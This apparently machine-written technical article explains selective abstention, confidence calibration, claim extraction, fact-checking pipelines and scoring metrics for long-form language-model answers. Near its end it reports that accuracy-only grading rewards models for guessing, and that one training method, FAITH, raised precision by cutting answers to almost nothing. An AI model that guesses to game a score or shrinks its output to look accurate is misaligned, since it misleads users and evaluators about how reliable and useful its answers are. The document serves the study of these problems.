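# Selective Abstention and Confident Errors in Long-Form Language Model Output

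## What selective abstention is and why long answers complicate it

Selective abstention is a way to make a language model's output more reliable by stating the parts of an answer that are probably right and withholding the parts that are probably wrong. A language model is a computer program that continues the text a user gives it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When asked for a biography or an explanation of a disease, a chatbot usually replies with several sentences containing many separate statements. Such a reply is long-form output, and each short statement in it that a reader could judge true or false by itself is a claim. Long replies commonly mix true and false claims. Abstention removes some of the false claims, but it also removes some true ones because no known method separates the two perfectly.

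### How a language model produces text

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

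Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, so each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The product shrinks as the answer grows, so researchers often compare answers of different lengths using its $T$-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). This mean measures how expected the wording is, which is related to whether the answer is true but is not the same thing.

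Developers train a model in two stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model on sample instructions and on human preferences between answers, which turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use.

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once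 in the pretraining data, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound holds for models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text, as those of base models roughly do. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but its probabilities would no longer match those frequencies. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the same work for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

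### Reasons for not answering

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts a model's reasons for declining to answer into three groups: the question may have no definite answer, the model may not be confident enough in its answer, or answering may conflict with human values, for example by helping someone cause harm.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, some depend on personal opinion, and some leave out a necessary detail. In one example, a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. Even a model with perfect medical knowledge should ask for the weight.

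Refusals made for different reasons can look the same. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of matched prompts to compare refusals based on knowledge with refusals based on safety. A request for a phone number, for example, can name a person who does not exist or a real person whose number is private, and a model may decline both in nearly the same words. In the six models they examined, the two kinds of refusal shifted the internal activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean identical directions). Each kind also had a smaller component of its own, which became more prominent in the later layers. Their "knowledge-based" category includes questions about invented people, which Wen and colleagues would count as unanswerable,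 so the category boundaries vary between studies.

Selective abstention applies when a question has an answer and nothing forbids giving it, but the model may get it wrong. A confidence threshold suits this case. It works poorly for questions that have no answer or that the model should not answer. For example, a model can be highly confident in instructions that are correct but dangerous.

### A model and a rule for when to answer

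The standard formal account comes from image recognition. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective predictor as a pair $(f, g)$. The model $f$ produces an answer $f(x)$ to an input $x$. The rule $g$ decides whether to release it, and it does so by comparing a confidence score $\kappa(x)$ with a threshold $\theta$:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 \text{ (abstain)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

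Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage, written $\phi$, is the share of inputs that receive an answer. Selective risk, written $R$, is the share of errors among the answers given. With $\ell = 1$ for a wrong answer and $\ell = 0$ for a right one, and $E$ for the average over inputs,

$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a classifier that was wrong about 6% of the time on a standard set of small photographs. It kept its error rate below 1% by answering for only 79% of the images.

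Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% wrongly. Its older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and answered 75% wrongly. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy over all questions, but its selective risk is 76% at 99% coverage, compared with 54% at 48% coverage for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

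Even with these figures, we cannot tell which model is better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. A fair comparison therefore measures both models at the same coverage, or measures their risk at every level of coverage as the threshold changes. This is easy when the rule $g$ is separate from the model, because an operator can then adjust $\theta$. Developers can instead train a model to decide when to abstain, but each model trained this way has one answer rate that is hard to change afterwards.

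### Calibration and ranking

The confidence score can come from token probabilities, a percentage the model generates when prompted, or some other signal. Whatever its source, the score can be good or bad in two separate ways.

The first is calibration. A score is calibrated if claims with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts $N$ claims into $M$ bins by their score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual share of right claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

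$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The second is ranking, also called discrimination, which is whether right claims get higher scores than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

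A model that attaches 95% confidence to every claim and gets 95% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its AUROC would be 0.5, with ties counted as half a win, and no confidence threshold could separate its correct claims from its incorrect ones, because every threshold would keep either all the claims or none of them.

If the model instead gives 96% to each right claim and 95% to each wrong one, and only half its claims are right, the ranking is perfect and a threshold of 96% removes every error. But the calibration is terrible, because claims with about 95% confidence are right only half the time. The ECE is 0.455 with both scores in one bin and 0.495 with a bin for each, so it also depends on how the researcher draws the bins.

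Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, where people and programs need confidence numbers that match how often the answers are correct. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families and found no calibration results. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, recommend putting discrimination first. Their case is stronger for abstention itself, because a threshold only separates high scores from low ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv had earlier noted that selection needs a coherent ranking, not true probabilities. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold without a set of checked examples to test it on.

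When a model's confidence scores do a poor job of ranking correct answers above wrong ones, it must discard many correct answers to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues report that AUROC, a measure of this ranking, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, nearly all of them short. A study of biographies, which are closer to long-form output, found 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini. Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of short answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28%.

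### Confident errors

A confident error is a false claim whose confidence score lies above the threshold in use, so that the abstention policy lets it through. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the score and 0.95 as the threshold. They put about 22,000 short factual questions to pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and sorted the answers by whether they were right and whether they passed. The counts for one pair, Mistral-7B, with the coverage and selective risk that follow from them, are these:

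| Mistral-7B | Right, passes | Wrong, passes | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,378 | 97 | 9,256 | 10,525 | 11% | 4% |
| Instruction-tuned | 4,133 | 1,366 | 5,125 | 11,605 | 25% | 25% |

For the instruction-tuned model, the threshold cuts the error rate from 58% to 25%, but it withholds more correct answers than it releases. It also leaves 1,366 confident errors, compared with 97 for the base model at the same threshold.

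Whether a false answer counts as a confident error thus depends on the score and the threshold, and a count of confident errors means little unless both are reported. With a stricter threshold, some of the 1,366 would become withheld errors even though the answers stayed the same. The choice of score matters as much. If a ten-token answer has a geometric mean of 0.95, the product of its token probabilities is only 0.60, so if the answer is false, it is a confident error under the first score and a withheld error under the second.

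Yona and colleagues use "confident error" in another sense, to mean false information delivered without appropriate qualification. This sense depends on how the answer is worded. A model can state a claim flatly despite a low internal score, or add "probably" to a claim with a high one.

### From one answer to many claims

Selective abstention works well when an answer is a single name or date. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) illustrates the problem with longer text using the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897," which contains a profession, a nationality and a birth date. Suppose a model gets the year wrong and writes 1898. A policy that must accept or reject the whole sentence will either pass on the false date or discard two true claims along with it.

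The problem grows quickly with length. If each claim in a biography has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a biography of 30 claims has only a 21% chance of being entirely right. Releasing only flawless biographies would mean withholding most of them, even though about 95% of the claims across all the biographies would be true.

A single score for a long passage can also hide an uncertain detail. In a sentence of 50 tokens, for example, 49 might have a probability of 0.995 and one, the year of birth, a probability of 0.1. The geometric mean is still just over 0.95, so the sentence would pass the threshold that Huang and colleagues use, even though the year's low probability signalled a possible error.

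In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard stated in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were nearly two decades old. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about 100 billion dollars in market value as the error drew attention. The rest of the answer was reasonable, and Goren and colleagues point out that a slightly vaguer claim, that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets, would have been true.

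The natural remedy is to apply the rule $g$ to each claim separately. Coverage then becomes the share of claims, or of information, that is kept, and selective risk becomes the share of kept claims that are false. But many different biographies of Earhart would be acceptable, so there is no single correct text to compare a new one with. Unlike an answer to a quiz question, a biography also has to be divided into claims, and someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Her birth date could count as one claim or as three, and a model may assign high confidence to the month and the year but not the day.

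## Splitting a long answer into claims and checking them

To test a confidence threshold on the claims in a biography, a researcher needs to list the claims and label each one true or false. Most pipelines do this in four steps. Given the sentence "She flew the Atlantic alone in 1932 and received the Distinguished Flying Cross," from a biography of Amelia Earhart, a language model first splits it into two claims, one about the flight and one about the medal. It then replaces "she" with "Amelia Earhart" in both, so that each makes sense on its own. Next, a search program looks for passages about the flight and the medal. Finally, a language model compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported or not supported.

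### FActScore, LongFact and their successors

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established this procedure on long-form output in *FActScore*. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search engine PerplexityAI for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims and checked each claim against English Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 claims, and 40% of its sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims.

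The score of a response $y$ is the share of its claims $A_y$ that a chosen source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it does not decline. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, ranging from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The definition gives every claim equal weight and assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim.

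Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and has a language model label the claim true or false. The best version for each system estimated the average score to within two percentage points. Its individual labels were less reliable than the average, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT labeled individual claims more accurately than a smaller Llama model did, but most of its mistakes were unsupported claims labeled as true, which inflated the average. Testing an abstention policy requires accurate individual labels, because a threshold applies to each claim separately.

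In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and a checker called SAFE that uses Google Search. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards claims that are irrelevant to the question, and runs up to five searches for each remaining claim. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a single claim can take 13 calls to language models and the search engine.

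Both sets of prompts are still in use, often with a different checker. *IUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in long answers, used FActScore's biographies and 50 LongFact prompts whose subjects have Wikipedia pages, and had GPT-4o label the claims. FActScore's code comes with a copy of Wikipedia that is now out of date, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. A later checker, VeriScore, extracts only claims that a search could verify and uses the neighbouring sentences when splitting the answer, so it needs no separate rewriting step. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) chose it over FActScore and SAFE partly because it works on a wider range of topics. VeriFastScore trains one model to split answers into claims and label them together. EAVer, the checker that Zheng and colleagues built, groups claims about the same person or thing and searches only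 when its confidence is low for at least one claim in the group.

### Where one claim ends and the next begins

No fixed rule determines how finely to split a sentence, and the choice changes the score. In the earlier example, where the sentence about Earhart gives the wrong birth year, two of three claims are true if the birth date counts as one claim, and four of five are true if the day, month and year count separately.

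A language model may also split the same text differently each time. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. They also had two people examine 300 of the extracted claims, and both judged that 24 were not claims.

Fixed rules remove this variation. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) presents a segmenter that starts a new piece at each punctuation mark or common function word, such as "in" or "was", and treats several in a row as one boundary. It splits "Amelia Earhart was born in Kansas in 1897" into "Amelia Earhart", "was born", "in Kansas" and "in 1897". Segmenting takes 0.2% of the time the model needed to write the text, while having a language model list the claims takes at least as much computation as writing the text did.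 Each piece is also a run of the model's own tokens, so a researcher can compute a confidence score for it directly from the token probabilities. Claims rewritten by a language model have to be traced back to the original words first, which one earlier system failed to do for about 5% of claims. But a rule-based piece such as "was born" means little without the rest of the sentence.

Dentan and colleagues used this segmenter to build a dataset, also called MUCH. It contains 4,873 answers by four small models in English, French, Spanish and German, divided into 20,751 labelled pieces. For every token it includes 24 logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, so researchers can try new confidence methods without generating the answers again. The best of five existing methods reached an AUROC of 0.77 but took longer to run than the models took to write the answers. Simple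 scores based on token probabilities reached about 0.73 with almost no extra computation.

These results come from short answers, which average 24.5 tokens, and the dataset leaves out many of the difficult cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled every piece using a Wikipedia page, and Dentan and colleagues kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every piece. This removed about a quarter of the answers, which were longer on average than the ones kept. The remaining labels are good, since human annotators agreed with them nearly as well as with each other, but a method's AUROC might well be lower on the ambiguous answers that were removed.

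### Claims that lose their context

An extracted claim can name its subject clearly but omit a condition that its meaning depends on. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from long answers to real users' questions. About 13% were incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition and 38% had unclear names or concepts. One answer stated that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the price drop without the condition, so the claim read as a forecast.

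SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 causal or temporal links per answer. If an answer describes two events correctly but is wrong that one caused the other, a checker given a list of only the two events will find no error.

Liu and colleagues' own checker, VeriFact, adds a repair step. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links, and if any one of them flags a problem, VeriFact rewrites the claim or adds another. On a test set chosen because it had many such problems, 23% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 57% of SAFE's. When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, 25% of the repaired claims received a different label. Far fewer were supported and many more were contradicted, so lost context tends to make a model look more accurate than it is.

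### Missing evidence and wrong verdicts

A true claim that no retrieved passage mentions gets the same label as a false one. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all about little-known people, and searched the rest of the web for evidence. Three turned out to be true, including one that gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which appears in Google Books but not in Wikipedia.

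The source used to check claims can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. They found the same weakness when they had people check VeriScore's labels. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it labeled supported but only 65% of those it labeled unsupported.

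Checkers also accept false claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors by their most accurate checker and found that in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, irrelevant passages misled the checker. When the passages don't settle a claim, a language model used as a checker may rely on associations from its training. Several versions of the checker accepted the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", probably because of the name, although a Wikipedia passage calls Oboh a Canadian architect. Such mistakes are especially harmful in a study of abstention because the model that wrote the biography may have made the same association with high confidence, and its error would then count as a correct claim.

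Some claims have no clear label even for a careful human. Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page has "inventor" in its title because he is widely credited with inventing the metal detector, but he commercialized the device rather than inventing it. Annotators disagreed over whether Wikipedia supports the claim that Fischer is an inventor.

Estimates of how many false claims get through vary widely. Zheng and colleagues tested several checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with 6,954 human-labelled claims. The column "Match with human claims" gives an F1 score, which combines the share of the checker's claims that match a human-written one with the share of human-written claims that the checker found. The score falls when a checker splits more finely than the annotators did, so a low value does not always mean bad splitting. The search counts are averages over FaStFact-Bench and a second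 set.

| Checker | Unsupported claims labelled supported | Match with human claims | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 47% | 31% | 36 |
| SAFE | 66% | 57% | 107 |
| VeriScore | 50% | 47% | 19 |
| VeriFastScore | 36% | 46% | 16 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 36% | 74% | 3 |

In this test VeriScore accepted half of the unsupported claims. The human check by Amatya and colleagues implies that it accepted only about 4% of them, if it accepted about half of all the claims on which the annotators agreed. The two studies used different answers and annotators, and the 4% leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were presumably harder. A checker's error rate on one dataset is evidently a poor guide to its error rate on another. Researchers who rely on automatic labels, as Goren and colleagues do with an agent that consults Wikipedia, should therefore have people check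 a sample from their own data. Tasks whose answers a program can compute don't need a judge.

### How random label errors affect AUROC

Suppose a test set has 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and a detector gives every true claim a higher score than every false one. Its AUROC is 1. Now suppose the checker, at random, labels 20 of the true claims unsupported and 20 of the false claims supported. The measured AUROC comes from pairs of one claim labelled supported and one labelled unsupported:

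- In 64% of such pairs (0.8 × 0.8) both labels are right, and the detector ranks the pair correctly.
- In 4% (0.2 × 0.2) both labels are wrong, so the detector's correct ranking counts as a mistake.
- In the other 32% the two claims are both true or both false, and the result is a coin flip.

The measured AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the detector made no mistakes. A policy that withholds the lower-scoring half keeps exactly the 100 true claims, but the checker has labelled 20 of them unsupported, so the measured selective risk is 20% when the true risk is zero.

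Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the general relationship. Let $p$ be the share of "supported" labels that are right and $q$ the share of "unsupported" labels that are right. If the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(p + q - 1)$$

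With the rates from the human check of VeriScore, $p = 0.97$ and $q = 0.65$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.72. Poor labels could therefore explain some of the modest AUROCs in published work.

Random labelling errors move every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so on average they shrink the differences between detectors without changing their ranking. With the labels in the example above, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 would score 0.71 and 0.68, and a researcher would need more claims to tell them apart.

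### Label errors that depend on the confidence score

Label errors do more damage when they share a cause with the confidence score, such as the length of the answer. Suppose 100 answers are half right and half wrong, and in each half 25 are short and 25 are long. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and a detector that just scores short answers higher has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the checker marks all the long correct answers wrong. Only the 25 short correct answers still count as right, while 50 of the 75 answers marked wrong are long. The useless detector's measured AUROC rises to 0.83. A real detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, whose scores do not depend on length, falls to 0.70, so a researcher comparing the two would pick the useless one.

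Santilli and colleagues found this effect in existing evaluation methods. They compared eight confidence methods on single-sentence answers from four models to four sets of questions, changing only how they marked the answers. Some popular marking methods count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer and penalize extra words, so they favour short answers. The product of token probabilities also favours short answers. Under these marking methods, answer length was competitive with real confidence methods, but it ranked last when language models did the marking.

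Language models also agreed best with human judgments on 450 of the answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend using them as judges once they have been checked against human labels. They warn that the problem could return if the same model both judges the answers and supplies the confidence scores.

Claim checkers for long answers may share biases with a confidence score, even though they do not count shared words. True claims about obscure people are less likely to have a source online, and a model may also be less confident about them. When a checker wrongly rejects such a claim, the confidence score looks better than it is. The same happens when the checker and the model share a false association, as in the Oboh example, because the checker marks a confident error as correct. EAVer carries a similar risk because it saves searches by accepting or rejecting some claims without looking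 anything up. On one test set, 85% of its verdicts on the claims it rated high-confidence were correct.

### Why precision needs recall

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Even if every claim is labeled correctly, a model can raise its precision by writing less. Amatya and colleagues applied five training methods meant to improve accuracy to the same Llama model. One of them, FAITH, reduced the model's biographies to about one sentence, with an average of 0.6 claims instead of 28. It had the highest precision of all, 37% compared with 35% for the original model. On more general prompts, most of its answers contained no claims at all. Its precision there was 10% if those answers counted as zero and 78% if they were left out.

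An abstention policy shortens answers on purpose, so it has the same problem. The solution is to measure recall too, which is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that appear in the output. Unlike coverage, which compares what the policy kept with what the model first wrote, recall also accounts for facts the model never mentioned.

SAFE's authors approximated recall with a target number of facts, $K$. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported,

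$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

With $K = 20$, an answer consisting of one true claim has perfect precision but an $F_1@K$ of only 0.10, while an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.80. In the FAITH experiment, recall measured this way was 47% for the original model's biographies and 2% for FAITH's.

$F_1@K$ has two weaknesses. It rewards any true claim, even one that doesn't answer the question. Among models that wrote at length, over a third of each model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. The score also depends on $K$, which researchers often set to the median number of claims that a group of models produces. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group could move the score for identical answers by more than 0.1.

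Liu and colleagues instead list the facts that an answer to each question should contain. Their benchmark, FactRBench, has 1,096 questions. For 447 questions from Reddit, the lists come from highly rated human answers. For the other 649, they come from four language models' claims, provided those claims passed VeriFact's check. The lists make it possible to measure what an answer leaves out. For example, when asked why English is not the official language of the United States, Llama-3.1-70B correctly stated that the country had no official language but did not explain why. Its answer scored 100% on precision and 34% on recall.

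The source of the reference facts affects the comparison between models. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B both had a precision of about 83%, but GPT-4o's overall recall was 52% and Qwen's was 44%. GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied reference facts. On the Reddit questions, where people supplied the facts, both models had a recall of about 17%.

A list of reference facts usually includes both essential and trivial ones. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, ask a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r$) and for salience, or how central it is to the topic ($s$). They rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them, with adjustable weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to get the importance of fact $k$:

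$$\text{imp}_k = \alpha \, \frac{r_k - 1}{4} + \beta \, \frac{s_k - 1}{4}, \qquad R^w = \frac{\sum_{k \text{ covered}} \text{imp}_k}{\sum_k \text{imp}_k}$$

Suppose a reference list for Earhart has three facts, with both weights set to 1. The fact that she was an aviator has two ratings of 5 and an importance of 2. The other two facts are minor, with importances of 0.75 and 0.5. An answer that includes only her profession has an ordinary recall of 33% but a weighted recall of 62%. A policy that withholds the minor facts therefore loses less weighted recall than one that withholds her profession.

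Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, LongFact and a third set of long-form prompts. The models covered the few most important facts better than the full lists of facts. The paper concludes that models do better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision. No model had a precision above 15% on biographies. These figures are probably too low, because most of the claims that failed were unsupported by the retrieved evidence, not contradicted by it, and some of the unsupported claims were probably true.

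## How an abstention policy is scored

Suppose a model writes ten claims about Amelia Earhart. A researcher labels each one true or false and ranks them by confidence score, and the claims at ranks 2, 8 and 10 are false. A policy that keeps the top seven withholds two of the three errors and one true claim. Judging that result requires comparing it with the results of other thresholds and deciding how bad an error is compared with an omission.

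### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the threshold past one claim at a time gives ten possible cut-offs.

| Claims kept | Errors among them | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all ten claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 2 | 22% | 20% |
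| 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. With a good confidence score, the curve starts near zero and rises to the model's overall error rate as a lower threshold admits weaker claims. Here it rises to 50% at the second claim, falls to 14% at the seventh and ends at 30%, so keeping only the top two claims would give a higher error rate than keeping them all.

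The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number, and lower is better. With $e_k$ for the number of errors among the top $k$ of $n$ claims, it is the mean selective risk over all the cut-offs:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{k}$$

The AURC for the ten claims is 0.237. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk at a randomly chosen target coverage. A random ranking of these claims would average 0.30, and the best possible ranking, with the three errors last, would score 0.065. AURC can't reach zero if the model makes any errors, so a difference between two models may come from their accuracy rather than how well they rank their claims.

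An error at rank $r$ counts at every cut-off from $r$ onwards, and it counts most where few claims are kept. The confident error at rank 2 contributes 0.193 to the AURC, over four-fifths of the total, while the errors at ranks 8 and 10 contribute 0.034 and 0.010. Swapping claims 2 and 9 would lower the AURC to its minimum of 0.065.

AUROC depends on the same ranking but is less sensitive to the order at the very top. The seven true and three false claims form 21 true-false pairs, and the true claim ranks higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. Six of the seven misordered pairs include claim 2.

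### Counting accepted errors over all claims

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that AURC gives far too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking, and proposes the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead. Generalized risk divides the accepted errors by all the claims, including those withheld, as in the last column of the table. It is the chance that a claim picked at random is both false and released. Its mean over the cut-offs is

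$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{n}$$

which comes to 0.13 for the ten claims and would be 0.06 with the errors ranked last.

Moving an error up one rank always adds 0.01 to this AUGRC. The same move adds about 0.01 to the AURC if the error goes from rank 10 to rank 9, but 0.10 if it goes from rank 2 to rank 1. Rankings with the same AUGRC can therefore have very different AURCs. Errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10 give an AURC of 0.324, and errors at ranks 4, 6 and 10 give 0.184, though the AUGRC is still 0.13 in both cases.

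For a fixed set of answers, AUGRC and AUROC always rank different sets of confidence scores in the same order, but AUGRC also includes a penalty for the number of errors. In the example, 7 pairs are in the wrong order, and the three errors would add 6 even if they came last, so the AUGRC is (7 + 6)/100.

The choice between AURC and generalized risk depends on how strict the policy will be. The first few terms of AURC rest on very few claims, so in a small test set one mislabelled claim can change the result substantially. But someone who plans to release only the most confident claims has good reason to care about errors among them, and generalized risk can understate those errors. If a policy keeps two of ten claims and one of the two is false, generalized risk is only 10%, although half of what the reader sees is false.

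Both areas also average over thresholds that an operator may never use. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) study yes-or-no decisions based on predicted probabilities. They prove that neither calibration error nor the area under the retention curve, a close relative of AURC, ranks models by their usefulness for such decisions under any mix of losses from errors. Changing one prediction can alter how much the others contribute to these measures, but the loss from a wrong decision about one case doesn't depend on the other cases. Schneider and colleagues recommend averaging usefulness directly over the range of losses likely in an application, which requires assigning numerical losses to errors.

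### Charging for wrong answers

Penalty scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it pays on average when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t$$

The penalty for an error sets the confidence threshold $t$. A 1-point penalty sets it at $t = 0.5$, a 3-point penalty at $t = 0.75$, and a 9-point penalty at $t = 0.9$.

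An equivalent version gives 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. With coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$, the average score is $\phi(1-R) + (1-\phi)t$. A policy that always abstains earns $t$, so the gain over saying nothing is

$$\text{gain} = \phi\,(1 - R - t)$$

This is the average penalty score multiplied by $1-t$, so both versions rank policies identically at any given $t$. The formula shows that a policy has to be more accurate than $t$ on what it keeps, and that it then earns more by keeping more. For the ten claims, the gains at several cut-offs are these:

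| Claims kept | Gain at $t = 0.5$ | Gain at $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 7 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 9 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| 10 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

At $t = 0.5$, releasing every claim scores nearly as well as the best cut-offs. At $t = 0.9$, the only cut-off that scores better than releasing nothing keeps one claim. Keeping seven earns six points for the true claims and loses nine for the error at rank 2. If the errors had ranked last, keeping seven would have earned seven points, for a gain of 0.07.

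### Accuracy-only grading and open rubrics

Ordinary accuracy is penalty scoring with $t = 0$. A wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that this holds whatever the model believes about the right answer. They argue that developers who choose models by accuracy end up favouring models that guess.

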